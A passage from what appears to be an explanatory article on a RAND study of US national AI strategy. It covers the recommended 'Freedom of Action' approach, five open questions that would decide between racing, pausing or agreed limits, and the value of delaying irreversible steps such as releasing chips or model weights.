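RAND's researchers think it is too early for the United States to commit to racing, pausing or sharing control. They recommend a strategy they call "Freedom of Action". According to Clark, the government would invest in AI safety, in ways to see what domestic and foreign AI systems can do, in technology for verifying agreements, and in emergency plans. It would also update its security agencies and help citizens and companies adapt. The best course after that would depend on five things nobody yet knows.

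| If it turns out that | The case is stronger for |
|---|---|
| AI is close to becoming extremely dangerous | Buying time and building defences |
| People and advanced AI can coexist stably | Building and deploying advanced AI |
| Countries can cooperate on restraint | Agreed limits |
| One country can gain and keep a decisive advantage | Acting alone |
| Governments can suppress rival AI programmes | Halting at home and forcing others to halt |

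Many of these investments would be useful whichever answers turned out to be right, including on whether a decisive lead is possible. Better monitoring, for example, would help both a country that wanted to race safely and one that wanted to verify a pause.

The strategy's weakness is that a government loses some options while it waits. A country that lets its companies race for two more years may find that automated research has advanced too far for any agreement it could once have verified. Rivals may also doubt that the United States is keeping an open mind, since the strategy's stated purpose includes securing its geopolitical advantage. Preparation also costs money that governments may not spend. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles the option RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. He compares it to spending everything on a car's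 engine and nothing on its brakes.

Some choices are much easier to reverse than others. A government can relax export controls next year, but it cannot easily recover chips it has let companies sell. A developer can wait to publish a model's weights, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. RAND's reasoning therefore favours delaying irreversible steps and starting early on work that takes years, such as developing verification technology and training inspectors who understand AI research.
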